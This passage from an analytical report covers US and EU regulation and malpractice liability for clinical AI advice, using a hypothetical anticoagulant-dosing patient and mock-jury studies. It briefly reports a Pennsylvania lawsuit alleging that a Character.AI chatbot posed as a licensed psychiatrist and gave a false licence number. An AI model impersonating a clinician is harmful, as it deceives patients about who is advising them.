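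A program that finds atrial fibrillation in the electrical trace of Mr Hollis's heart fails the first condition, because the trace is a pattern. Under the FDA's current guidance on the exemption, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a program that starts from a written diagnosis of atrial fibrillation and gives the doctor a prioritised list of treatments meets the third condition, and so does an alert about drug interactions. The chatbot that Mr Hollis asked about blood thinners could not use the exemption, because it advised a patient.

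All four conditions depend on what the software is intended for. A general chatbot with no intended medical purpose may not be a device, whatever doctors type into it. Two products could therefore give Mr Hollis's doctor the same paragraph about apixaban but each have a different legal status.

### What the FDA changed in January 2026

The FDA replaced its 2022 guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued the new version on 29 January with a small correction about time-critical decisions. The guidance isn't legally binding, but companies take note of it because it shows where the agency expects to act.

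| | 2022 guidance | January 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| One recommendation instead of a list | Fails the third condition | Still fails it, but the FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise qualifies |
| Time-critical decisions | Fail the third condition | Fail the fourth, because the clinician probably has no time to review the basis |
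| Automation bias | A reason for limits under the third condition | A reason for requiring independent review under the fourth |

The first change matters most for language models, whose answers often end with a single plan. One of the agency's new examples is a program that uses a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics to recommend a specific antibiotic for a doctor to consider.

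It is harder to decide whether "only one option is clinically appropriate" for Mr Hollis. If he takes apixaban, the label gives one dose, 5 mg. But whether he should take an anticoagulant at all depends on how he weighs the harm of a stroke against that of a bleed, so he has at least two reasonable options. A model's answer of "start apixaban 5 mg twice a day" settles both whether he should take an anticoagulant and at what dose.

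Urgency still counts against a product. Software that predicts a patient's risk of future heart trouble from weight, smoking and blood pressure can benefit from the new policy, but software that predicts an event in the next 24 hours can't. The FDA reasons that automation bias gets worse when people have no time to consider anything else.

Specialists disagree about how much has changed. Medmarc's *FDA Overhauls Guidance for Clinical Decision Support* describes a rewrite that "significantly relaxes" the rules, while the law firm Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) calls the updates "incremental". The rules are looser for a tool that gives one answer, but that tool still has to meet the fourth condition.

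### What independent review involves

To meet the fourth condition, the FDA recommends that a company:

- state the software's purpose and which clinicians and patients it is for
- list the information it needs, how to obtain it and how good it has to be
- describe in plain language how the company developed and tested it, on what data and with what results
- show the facts about each patient that bear on the recommendation, along with anything missing or unexpected.

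Companies can take another approach if it still lets the clinician independently review the basis for the advice. In two of the agency's examples, a product fails even though the decision isn't urgent and the clinician has enough time and training.

One program suggests what to do after a mammogram, using an algorithm trained on 100,000 cases. Its maker doesn't adequately disclose what the software takes from the patient's record, or how the cases used for development and testing differed. The doctor also can't see which variables most influenced the recommendation. A second program ranks treatments for depression using a database of clinical studies. It identifies the patient facts it used, but doesn't provide the full study reports or show which studies best match the patient.

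The condition does not require the doctor to do anything. A product can qualify because its maker designed it for review, even if many of the doctors who buy it accept its advice without reviewing it.

### Whether citations and reasons reveal the basis

None of the FDA's examples is explicitly a language model, so it is unclear how strictly the agency would apply the fourth condition to language models. That depends largely on what "basis" means.

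It could mean the evidence for the recommendation, in which case a tool with good citations can pass. If a model recommends 5 mg for Mr Hollis and links to the drug label, his doctor can check the dose without knowing how the model works. Links to full studies would also fix part of the problem with the depression tool.

"Basis" could instead mean whatever produced the recommendation. A language model would then probably fail the requirement, because its answer comes from a calculation over billions of learned numbers. The FDA wants clinicians to understand "how the logic was applied for the patient". A model can list facts as the most important, but the clinician can't tell whether those facts decided the answer.

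The guidance partly supports both readings. The first is more useful to a doctor who wants to know whether the advice is right, but it works only when a source can settle the matter. Suppose the model advises against an anticoagulant because "the risks outweigh the benefits in a frail man who falls", and links to three accurate studies of falls. The doctor can't learn from them how bad Mr Hollis thinks a bleed would be compared with a stroke, or that his blood count is missing. Even a citation on the right subject can make a wrong answer more convincing, as it seemed to do for the physicians who used CORA.

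| What the FDA recommends | What a language-model tool can offer | What remains difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and users | A clear statement from the maker | Doctors can ask it about almost anything |
| Required information | A list for each kind of question | It may answer without the patient's weight |
| Development and testing | Test results and a general description | Makers rarely disclose all the training text, and the results may not hold for the next model |
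| Facts and unknowns for this patient | A list of what is missing | It may not notice that a recorded weight is two years old |

A company could get closer to meeting the rules by narrowing the tool. It could, for example, answer only questions about doses, refuse to reply until it had the patient's age, weight and creatinine, and print the drug label's conditions next to those values. The FDA accepts a similar example, in which software for kidney failure shows how the patient's facts match a guideline and whether any expected information was missing. But such a tool would make little use of the fact that Mr Hollis lives alone, and taking in facts like that is the main attraction of a language model.

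### Objections from both sides

Some critics think the FDA regulates too much. Senator Bill Cassidy, who chairs the Senate's health committee, objected in 2024 that the agency had departed from the Cures Act. RAPS's *Senate HELP proposes reforms* describes a similar complaint in a committee report, that the 2022 guidance covered many decision support tools that Congress had deliberately excluded. The critics have a good argument, since the Act doesn't mention automation bias, urgency or the number of recommendations.

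The FDA's rule on urgency is defensible, because a doctor with no time can't review anything. Its preference for lists is harder to defend, because one recommendation with clear reasons can be easier to check than ten options. The radiologists who saw five possible diagnoses from GPT-4 were especially likely to choose a wrong one when it was listed first. The 2026 policy on single recommendations is therefore an improvement, but a change to the law would be more secure, because the policy is a promise not to enforce and the agency can withdraw it.

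Other critics think the FDA regulates too little. In a MedTech Dive article, the lawyer Suzanne Levy Friedman describes most generative AI tools on the market as "dancing around the FDA-regulated space". Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, wants stricter monitoring after a product goes on sale, and Luis Gil Abinader of the patient group Generation Patient wants more oversight of chatbots whether or not companies market them for health.

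Research on automation bias supports their concerns more than it supports the exemption. Congress assumed that a clinician who can review the basis for a recommendation won't rely primarily on the software, but trained doctors in *Trust or Verify?* did much worse when given faulty advice, even though they were free to check it. Requiring device review for every such tool wouldn't make doctors read more carefully, but it could reduce the errors they have to catch.

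A doctor may also not be free to disagree with the AI. According to Congress.wiki's *Right to Override Act* (2025), a Senate bill introduced in October 2025 would require organisations that use clinical AI to allow timely overrides and protect clinicians from retaliation. The bill had not advanced past introduction when that summary appeared.

### The FDA's plans for generative AI

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. It isn't draft guidance and changes no policy. The agency left open whether it would need new legal powers to carry out the ideas. The comment period closed on 19 October, and according to RAPS's *GenAI*, the agency received more than 500 comments with competing advice. It intends to use them to develop guidance, but had not issued any by November.

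The paper ranks risk along two scales, how independently the software acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) lists four levels of independence:

1. giving information that doesn't direct anyone, such as a heart risk score
2. giving information that directs action, such as telling someone to seek emergency care
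3. taking action under a clinician's supervision
4. taking action alone.

Advice on hydrocortisone cream for poison ivy ranks low and advice on adjusting insulin ranks high, although both are only information. A directive answer is still directive if it adds "talk to your doctor." The agency would also consider how a conversation develops, since a chatbot can start with general facts and end by telling someone what to do. That would improve on the Cures Act exemption, which suits software with one fixed function better than a model whose function can change with each question.

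Companies would test their products before sale, somewhat as medical schools test doctors. They would start with standard tests, then check the product under more realistic conditions, which could involve past cases, actors as patients, a trial, or a shadow mode like Penda's. The proposed tests cover dosing by weight and kidney function, and whether answers stay the same when a question is repeated or reworded. A model that gave Mr Hollis the wrong dose one time in five ought to do badly on both the dosing and consistency tests.

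The most contested idea is to accept more uncertainty before a product is sold in return for monitoring it more closely afterwards. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get devices authorised, strongly favours this because a trial before launch tests only one version of the software and can bankrupt a small company. Both points are fair, but monitoring finds failures only after the product is in use, and small samples can miss them. This approach makes most sense for products whose mistakes are easy to detect and reverse.

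It is also unclear how many generative AI products the FDA has authorised. A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that none of the more than 1,500 authorised AI devices was generative. Innolitics, however, says that UpDoc, which the FDA cleared in December 2025, has a language-model function. The two sources may only be defining generative devices differently, since Innolitics describes UpDoc as a conversational layer around a fixed protocol.

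Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA's paper shares some ideas with the fourth condition, including whether the user knows enough to evaluate an output. But the FDA's paper concerns devices, so a product that qualifies for the exemption would stay outside any framework that results. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) asks the agency to keep exempt products outside the framework.

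Congress may also act. Cassidy released a draft PATIENT AI Act on 29 October, with comments due by 1 December. According to Mintz's *FDA In Flux* (2026), the bill would set up review by outside organisations for low- or moderate-risk software devices, and a public meeting on who should be liable when AI is used in care. Cassidy leaves the Senate at the end of the year, so another senator would have to take it forward.

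### Human oversight in the European Union

The EU has no exemption for software that lets a clinician review the basis for its advice. Under its Medical Device Regulation, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is generally class IIa or higher, so an outside body has to assess it before sale. In 2017, under earlier rules, the EU's Court of Justice held that a prescribing program was a device if it used a patient's data to detect drug interactions or excessive doses. The alert about Mr Hollis's ibuprofen, which can be exempt in the United States, would therefore be a device in the EU. As in US law, a general chatbot may fall outside these rules if its maker doesn't intend it for medical use.

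The AI Act adds a duty of human oversight. It classes AI as high-risk if the AI is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that needs outside assessment. Article 14 then requires the company to design the system so that the people overseeing it can:

- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it goes wrong
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output
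- interrupt the system safely.

Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A hospital that employed Mr Hollis's doctor would have to make sure she understood the tool and was free to reject the dose it recommended. If she ran her own practice, she would have that duty herself.

This rule is stronger than the US condition because it covers the reviewer's training and authority as well as the software, but it doesn't require the reviewer to open a source or record a reason for each decision.

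These duties also don't apply yet. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for a list of high-risk uses that includes emergency triage, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The medical device rules do apply now, so a hospital can already ask a supplier for evidence that its tool works.

### Prescribing and licensing in the US states

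State law governs who may practise medicine and prescribe. Utah has a regulatory sandbox, in which a state office can suspend some rules for a limited time so that a company can test an AI product. In January 2026, Utah announced an agreement with Doctronic, a start-up whose AI renews prescriptions for people with long-term conditions. The agreement covers about 190 common drugs and excludes painkillers, drugs for attention deficit disorder and injections. The AI can't start a new treatment.

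Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug. After that, the AI can renew drugs in that class without a doctor approving each one first, though it must refer uncertain cases to a doctor. This rule gives human reviewers a more specific job than any other rule here, though the job is temporary for routine renewals.

If the doctors found no serious errors in 250 renewals, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 1.2%, because at that rate a sample of 250 would contain no serious errors about 5% of the time. The sample is even less informative about unusual patients. If one patient in 50 has kidney disease that affects the dose, the doctors would see only about five of them.

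Suppose apixaban were on the list and Mr Hollis asked for a renewal the week after his 80th birthday. If his creatinine were still 1.5 or higher, his dose should have dropped to 2.5 mg, so the AI would be wrong to renew the old prescription unchanged. A reviewer who only compared the new prescription with the old one would approve it. She would have to check his age and a recent blood test to catch the error.

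Software that decides on a patient's renewal without a clinician can't use the federal exemption, because it isn't giving recommendations to a professional. A state agreement doesn't prevent the FDA from treating it as a device, because Utah can suspend only its own rules.

In May 2026, Pennsylvania's Department of State and State Board of Medicine sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, under the state's licensing law. They allege that a chatbot character claimed to be a psychiatrist licensed in the state and gave an invalid licence number. The company says its characters are fictional. The case is about software posing as a doctor, so it neither restricts licensed doctors who consult a model nor sets a standard for how they should review its answers.

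Texas law comes closer to such a standard. It requires practitioners to tell patients about diagnostic AI and to review the records the AI creates, following the state medical board's standards for medical records. A doctor who lets a model write its reasoning into Mr Hollis's chart therefore has to read what the model wrote.

A recent FDA case outside AI suggests how a regulator might judge whether a review really took place. Mintz describes a September 2026 warning letter to a pharmacy that made its own versions of approved drugs. Prescribers had to explain why each patient needed a different version, but many of the explanations were identical, as if they had come from a menu. The FDA wrote that such menus call into question the "individualized nature" of the prescriber's judgement.

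Doctors who consult a language model have no such duty to explain themselves to the FDA. But "AI advice reviewed, agree" on forty charts in a row would look much like those menu choices. A note like the one about Mr Hollis's age, weight and dose would be much better evidence that somebody had thought about his case.

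## Liability for following or rejecting AI advice

The note about Mr Hollis's dose could one day affect a jury's decision. Device rules mainly bind the companies that sell decision-support software. If a patient is harmed and sues the doctor, the court will usually apply negligence law, which has no special rules for such software.

### The four parts of a negligence claim

A patient who sues for negligence has to prove:

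1. **Duty.** The doctor owed him care, which she does once she takes him on as a patient.
2. **Breach.** Her care fell below the standard of care, the level the law expects of a reasonably competent clinician in the same situation.
3. **Causation.** The breach caused his injury.
4. **Injury.** He suffered harm that a court can compensate.

Suppose Mr Hollis's doctor had accepted the model's 2.5 mg dose without checking it, and he had a disabling stroke six months later. Duty and injury would be easy to prove. Breach would be fairly easy to prove too, since he met only one of the label's three conditions for the lower dose and the doctor could have found that out in a minute.

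Causation would be harder, because people also have strokes on the full dose. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2 in 100 men like him have a stroke within a year on 5 mg and 3 in 100 on 2.5 mg. Two of every three strokes on the lower dose would then have happened anyway, so there is only about a one in three chance that the dose caused his. US and English courts generally ask whether the breach more likely than not caused the injury, and on these numbers he would lose. In general:

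chance that the error caused the injury ≈ 1 − (1 ÷ relative risk)

The error therefore has to more than double the risk. In the study by Yao and colleagues, the unjustified lower dose of apixaban was associated with nearly five times the risk of stroke, which would make the chance about 80%. But the true figure could have been as low as 1.3 times, which would make it about 23%, and an expert could defend either number. (Some US states also let patients claim for a lost chance of a better outcome.)

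### Proving the standard of care

Most jurors don't know what dose a competent doctor would choose, so experts have to tell them. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) compares how courts in the United States and Germany use medical experts. In the United States, each side hires its own experts and a lay jury usually decides which to believe. In Germany, the court routinely appoints an independent expert, whose opinion is often decisive. Courts in both countries now judge doctors less by what is customary and more by what a competent doctor would do with the knowledge and resources available.

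Either side in a malpractice case can use a clinical guideline. It usually counts as evidence of the standard of care without settling the matter, so a doctor can lose despite following it or win despite departing from it. *Practice Guidelines and Malpractice Litigation* (Hyams et al., 1995) found that guidelines played a part in about 7% of 259 malpractice claims, and counted against the doctor more often than in the doctor's favour.

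The strength of a recommendation should affect liability. Ignoring a strong recommendation is much better evidence of carelessness than asking the patient what he wants and then withholding a treatment that the panel only "suggests".

A language model's answer is poor evidence of what competent doctors do, because no expert panel backs it and it may be different the next day, but a lawyer can still show it to the jury.

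### The scenarios of Price, Gerke and Cohen

In *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (2019), law professors Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen analysed how US courts would probably treat a doctor who received AI advice. They varied whether the AI recommended standard care, whether its advice was right for the patient, and whether the doctor followed it.

| AI recommends | Advice is | Doctor | Patient | Doctor probably liable? |
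|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard care | Right | Follows | Does well | No |
| Standard care | Right | Rejects | Comes to harm | **Yes** |
| Standard care | Wrong | Follows | Comes to harm | No |
| Standard care | Wrong | Rejects | Does well | No |
| Nonstandard care | Right | Follows | Does well | No |
| Nonstandard care | Right | Rejects | Comes to harm | No |
| Nonstandard care | Wrong | Follows | Comes to harm | **Yes** |
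| Nonstandard care | Wrong | Rejects | Does well | No |

The doctor is probably liable in only two of the eight cases, and in both she gave nonstandard care to a patient who came to harm. Following or rejecting the AI's advice does not by itself affect her liability. If Mr Hollis's doctor had followed the model's recommendation of 2.5 mg and he had then had a stroke, she would probably have been liable, as in the seventh row.

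Price, Gerke and Cohen concluded that the legally safest way for a doctor to use AI is to confirm what she was already going to do. Using it only this way would waste much of its value. A doctor who follows a model's advice to give an unusual dose gains no legal protection if the advice is right, and bears the whole risk if it is wrong. Price and his colleagues expected this to change if AI advice became part of the standard of care.

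The table is also tidier than medicine, since starting an anticoagulant and leaving it out could both be standard care for Mr Hollis.

### How mock jurors rate the doctor

In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer tested these predictions on 2,000 US adults. Tacconelli and colleagues, including all three of these researchers, repeated the experiment with new participants in 2023 and 2024 and added German adults and German doctors. Each participant read about a woman with ovarian cancer who came to harm after chemotherapy. Her doctor had consulted the hospital's usual AI system, which recommended either the standard dose or a different one. The doctor then either accepted or rejected the advice. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision.

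The researchers compared the ratings with four models of how people assign liability:

- **Follow AI**: doctors are safer if they accept the AI's advice, whatever it is.
- **Follow standard care**: doctors are safer if they give standard care, whatever the AI recommends.
- **Follow both**: each of these helps, so a doctor who accepts standard advice is safest and one who rejects it is worst off.
- **Discretionary**: neither matters much, because people defer to the doctor.

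The next table arranges the average ratings by what the doctor did.

| AI advice and decision | Care the patient received | US adults | German doctors | German adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, accepted | Standard | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
| Nonstandard, accepted | Nonstandard | 5.16 | 6.07 | 4.80 |
| Nonstandard, rejected | Standard | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |
| Standard, rejected | Nonstandard | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |

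(The article prints the 6.07 as 60.07, an obvious slip on a seven-point scale.)

The US ratings fit "follow both", as they had in 2021. A doctor who rejected standard advice went against both the AI and customary practice, and got the lowest rating. When the AI gave nonstandard advice, she could follow only one of the two, and the ratings for accepting and rejecting the advice were close.

Averaged across the rows, accepting the AI's advice raised ratings by about 0.4 points among US adults, 0.5 among German doctors and 0.2 among German adults. Giving standard care raised them by about 0.3, 0.2 and 0.3 respectively. Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that "follow both" describes all three groups best, but for the German doctors the effect of standard care could easily be due to chance. The doctors' ratings fit "follow AI" about as well. That would be more worrying, because German courts rely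 on doctors to judge other doctors.

The researchers also describe accepting and rejecting nonstandard advice as statistically equivalent. Among US adults, their test would have counted any difference of less than about 0.8 points as equivalent, which is generous given that the difference they emphasise, between accepting and rejecting standard advice, was only 0.71. The US data do, however, make it unlikely that accepting nonstandard advice had an advantage of more than about 0.4 points. For the German doctors, the advantage could plausibly be as large as 0.67.

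Even the worst-rated decision scored above the middle of the scale, so the average participant leaned towards calling it reasonable. Participants rated the decision rather than choosing a verdict, so a doctor can't infer from a 0.7-point gap how many more lawsuits she would lose. Tacconelli and colleagues excluded the 43% of participants who didn't finish or failed attention checks. They had set these rules in advance, but the remaining participants may have been unusually careful readers.

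For Mr Hollis's doctor, the results are mostly reassuring. If she rejects a nonstandard recommendation of 2.5 mg and prescribes the dose on the label, her case most closely matches the "nonstandard, rejected" row. US adults rated that decision about as highly as accepting the advice. She would be in a weaker position if the model had recommended 5 mg and she had chosen 2.5 mg because he seemed frail.

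*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* suggests that doctors benefit legally from accepting AI advice, even if the advice is nonstandard. Relias Media's *Artificial Intelligence Viewed Favorably by Juries, Research Suggests* turns this into a rule that doctors should follow AI unless they feel strongly that it is wrong. One story about chemotherapy is weak evidence for such a rule, and Alexander Stremitzer, who worked on both experiments, calls the first "just one piece of the complex picture". The hospital in the story had also adopted the AI tool, and jurors might judge a doctor less favourably if she had followed a free chatbot on her own phone.

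### When the AI finds what the doctor missed

Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues at Brown University tested a different situation, in which a radiologist misses something on a scan. Their study appeared in *NEJM AI* on 22 May 2025, according to *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* in the radiology news outlet AuntMinnie. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) covered the results on 23 November.

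In one case, 652 participants read about a missed brain bleed that left the patient with irreversible brain damage. In the other, 682 read about a missed lung cancer that led to the patient's death. The researchers randomly gave each participant one of five versions of the case and asked whether the radiologist had met her duty of care. The table shows the share who answered no, which counted as siding with the plaintiff.

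| Version | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it, with its error rate | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it, with its error rate | 48.8% | 73.1% |

When the AI had found the bleed that the radiologist missed, 72.9% of participants sided with the plaintiff, about 17 percentage points more than when there was no AI. When the AI had also missed the bleed, the share was not clearly different from the share without AI. An AI that catches a radiologist's mistake can therefore hurt her defence more than one that makes the same mistake helps it. In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), Bernstein suggests that people tend to think of AI as magic that "gets everything perfect".

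The error rates in the last column are of two kinds. When the AI had found the abnormality, some participants learned its false discovery rate, the share of its warnings that are false, which was 50%. When the AI had missed it, some learned its false omission rate, the share of its all-clears that are wrong, which was 1%. Learning either rate helped the radiologist's defence in the brain-bleed case. If half of all warnings are false, a careful radiologist will dismiss many of them. And if only one all-clear in a hundred is wrong, a bleed that the AI missed was probably hard to see. In the lung cancer case the changes were smaller, and with roughly 136 people in each group they could be due to chance.

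Even a good AI tool can have a high false discovery rate when the condition is rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 scans show a bleed, and the AI flags 90% of those and 5% of the rest. It gives 18 true warnings and 49 false ones, so its false discovery rate is 73%. A jury that hears only that the AI "catches 90% of bleeds" will be misled about how often the warnings the radiologist saw were correct.

A doctor who rejects an AI's treatment advice usually cannot cite an error rate for that kind of advice. For example, nobody publishes how often a particular model is wrong when it recommends a reduced dose of apixaban. The doctor's lawyer might cite a general test of errors, such as the one by Wu and colleagues, but the other side could reply that the test covered different questions and perhaps an earlier model.

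### Reading the scan twice

The Brown group's next study, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, appeared in *Nature Health* on 10 March 2026. It used the brain-bleed case again, and the AI had correctly flagged the scan. Half of the participants read that the radiologist had looked at the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. The other half read that she had looked twice, first without the AI and then with it. In both versions, she missed the bleed and the patient received a clot-dissolving drug, which makes bleeding worse.

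Mock jurors were almost 50% more likely to side with the plaintiff when the radiologist read the scan once rather than twice, according to Penn State, where one of the researchers works. Participants seem to have judged how much care she took as well as what she found, which is roughly what the law requires of jurors. That would explain why they were more lenient when she looked twice, even though she had two chances to find the bleed.

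In an interview with AJMC (2026), a managed-care journal, Bernstein says that each practice has to weigh the time a second reading takes against the lower legal risk. According to AJMC's news report on the study, nobody knows whether reading twice would also help a radiologist when the AI had missed the abnormality.

For treatment advice, the equivalent is to write down a plan before asking the model. This takes little effort and may also make a doctor look more careful to a jury, though that is only a guess based on radiology.

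### From mock verdicts to real lawsuits

All these participants decided alone after reading a short account of a case. Real jurors hear witnesses for days and then argue with one another, which could shrink or enlarge the effect of AI. It might shrink if an expert persuaded them that AI makes mistakes. But it might grow during deliberation, since Kalven and Zeisel found in *The American Jury* (1966) that the side with a majority on the first ballot usually won in criminal trials. If first opinions in a jury of twelve matched the brain-bleed results, most jurors would initially side with the plaintiff in about 56% of juries when there was no AI and about 92% when the AI had found the bleed. This gap in initial majorities would be 36 points, compared with the 17-point gap between individual participants.

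The overall level of these mock verdicts is a poor forecast of how real claims end. Jena and colleagues (2012) found that fewer than 5% of US malpractice claims that reached litigation ended in a trial verdict, and that doctors won about four in five of those. Most claims are dismissed or settled. AI advice could still affect these claims, since a lawyer who finds an ignored AI warning in the records may take a case they would otherwise have refused, or ask for more money to settle it.

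The experiments also cover only three kinds of case: chemotherapy, a brain bleed and lung cancer. In the two imaging cases, the AI flagged a real abnormality. Nobody has shown mock jurors a page of language-model advice that was partly right and partly wrong, which is what Mr Hollis's doctor received.

Finally, every patient in the experiments had already come to harm. As Tacconelli and colleagues point out, a doctor's legal risk also depends on how often that happens:

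risk of liability = chance of harm × chance of liability if there is harm

Suppose a doctor disagrees with a model's advice about 1,000 patients and is right about 600 of them, and that 5% of wrong decisions harm the patient. If she always follows the advice, she makes 600 wrong decisions and harms 30 patients. If she always keeps to her own view, she makes 400 and harms 20. Suppose also that every harmed patient sues, and that juries find her liable in 40% of cases where she followed the advice and 55% of cases where she rejected it. She would then lose 12 lawsuits by following the advice and 11 by rejecting it, even though juries are harsher on her when she rejects it.

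These numbers are based on the assumption that the doctor is right more often than the model when they disagree. The physicians who used CORA were right in only about a third of the disagreements in which either they or CORA had the correct answer. A doctor with that record would do better to follow the model, both for her patients and in court.

### Defensive medicine

Defensive medicine is care that a doctor gives mainly to protect herself from a lawsuit. In a survey by Studdert and colleagues (2005), 93% of specialists in high-risk fields in Pennsylvania said they practised it, though doctors who resent malpractice law have some reason to say so. Bernstein fears that AI will lead to more of it, because a radiologist who worries about contradicting the software can order another scan. This is still a prediction, because his studies looked at juries and can't show whether radiologists do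 this.

Fear of a lawsuit could plausibly lead radiologists to act on AI warnings. *Radiologist burnout* cites a survey in which more than 52% of breast-imaging specialists named this fear as a source of stress. In the invented example above, a radiologist who ordered a follow-up scan after every AI warning would order 49 unnecessary ones, and those scans would add cost and worry and delay other patients.

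Some of this caution could still be worthwhile. If she would otherwise have wrongly dismissed one of the 18 true warnings, the 49 extra scans would find one more brain bleed, and many patients would accept that trade-off. The policy is harder to defend if she could have recognized most of the false alarms by looking at the scan again for a minute.

Language models could cause a different kind of defensive medicine. If a doctor asks a model for a complete plan, it may list fifteen things to do, and a lawyer could later ask her about each one she leaves out. For Mr Hollis, the list might include a brain scan after his fall and a week of heart monitoring. If he tripped on a rug, hit only his hip and feels well, neither may be useful, but ordering both is quicker than explaining why she didn't. In the Kano trial, health workers included more useless tests in their plans after reading a model's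 comments, even without any threat of a lawsuit.

### Hospitals and developers

A hospital is usually liable for the negligence of the doctors it employs. It can also be negligent itself, for example by buying a tool that nobody has tested on patients like the hospital's, or by leaving an alert switched on after staff have reported that it is wrong. According to KFF, California has passed a law requiring health facilities to make sure clinicians keep their independent judgement when they use clinical AI. A hospital that disciplined doctors for rejecting a model's advice could breach such a law.

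A patient who sues the developer faces more obstacles. The patient has to show that the software was defective or the company was careless, and that the defect or carelessness caused the injury even though a doctor made the final decision. *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology*, a review of ethics and law, adds that it is hard to prove what caused an error when nobody can see how the model reached its answer.

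*Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems* (2023) was a wrongful death case over a screening tool for heart abnormalities. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that the developer escaped liability in the Alabama Supreme Court because its licensing agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. One state's ruling on one contract doesn't bind other courts, and the care in question took place before doctors had language models. But nearly every maker of clinical AI can include a similar clause in its licence, and if courts generally accepted such clauses, doctors would be liable for software they had no way to test.

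A hospital may end up paying for an AI developer's mistake if it signs a contract with an indemnification clause, in which it promises to pay the developer's legal costs and damages. The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US doctors' organisation, objects to such clauses in its liability framework, which Bruce (2026) describes in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*.

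Some courts are looking more closely at companies. Two patients who had strokes after sinus surgery have sued over TruDi, a system that shows surgeons where their instruments are and has had AI features since 2021. They allege that the system was involved in the artery injuries behind their strokes, and one claims that it gave her surgeon the wrong position. The owner of Acclarent, which makes TruDi, says no evidence links the AI to the injuries. *When medical AI reaches the court* (Asharq Al-Awsat, 2026) reports that a Texas appeals court rejected Acclarent's petition over the disclosure of redacted parts of documents on 21 September 2026. The ruling didn't find the company at fault, but it matters because a company's records may show what it knew about its product's errors, which patients and surgeons can't find out alone.

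### The American Medical Association's proposal

The AMA has argued for a different division of liability for much of autumn 2026. Its framework for AI that acts with some independence, published on 13 October, would hold people accountable according to their authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm (Kallur, *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*). A later issue brief gives doctors, developers and health organisations separate duties. The AMA argues that doctors shouldn't have to stand between AI and patients when so much about the software is outside their control (Vaidya, 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*).

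On 9 November its House of Delegates adopted a policy that calls for new federal and state laws. These would:

- protect doctors from liability when they decline to use an AI tool or to follow its advice
- protect them when a product injures a patient although they used it as intended
- make hospitals, insurers or vendors responsible for harm from a tool that they require doctors to use
- require AI companies to carry enough liability insurance and to disclose their products' limits and performance.

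NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice* reports the first of these, and Bettelheim the others.

The last two are easy to support. A hospital that forces a tool on its doctors takes a decision away from them, and an injured patient gains little from a right to sue a start-up with no money. The AMA also offers a good example for the second, in which a model gives plausible advice based on incomplete laboratory results that the doctor can't verify.

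Together, though, the first two could protect a doctor whether she followed the advice or not. Taken literally, they would leave her little legal reason to check it and some patients with nobody to sue. The AMA represents doctors, so its policy predictably favours them. A narrower rule would meet the AMA's main concern. Rejecting AI advice would not by itself count as evidence of negligence, but the doctor's care would still have to meet the usual standard. This rule would protect Mr Hollis's doctor if she rejected 2.5 mg because of the label, but not if she rejected 5 mg without a reason.

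Doctors have some cause to complain about how people assign blame. Bettelheim quotes a 2025 article in *JAMA Health Forum* in which Johns Hopkins researchers found that physicians consistently appeared more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators. The researchers attribute this to a belief that the person who operates a technology controls it. That belief is fair for a doctor who chooses to ask the software a question, but much less so for one whose hospital runs it in the background to sort her patients before she sees them.

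The replies from other groups mostly address who should monitor AI, and only indirectly who should pay. Hospitals generally want developers to monitor their systems' performance, because flaws are hard to spot from outside. AdvaMed, which represents device makers, wants the FDA to keep its current approach and avoid extra monitoring that isn't tied to a product's risk. If both got what they wanted, nobody would have a clear duty to notice when a model started giving bad advice.

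### Product liability in the European Union

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market from 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the company was careless.

Several of its rules deal with the obstacles that patients face elsewhere. A court can order a company to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if the company refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect or causal link that the patient shows is likely. A company can also be liable for a defect it introduces in a later update. It can't exclude its liability to the injured person by contract, so a licence like the one in Alabama would not be enough to protect a developer from a patient's claim.

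Member states have until the same date to adopt the directive into national law. If a country is late, a patient there can't simply sue a company under the directive, so hospitals and patients need to check their national law. Products already on the market stay under the old rules, which date from 1985 and don't mention software. It may be hard to decide which rules cover a tool whose maker replaces the underlying model every few months, although a large enough change can make the tool a new product.

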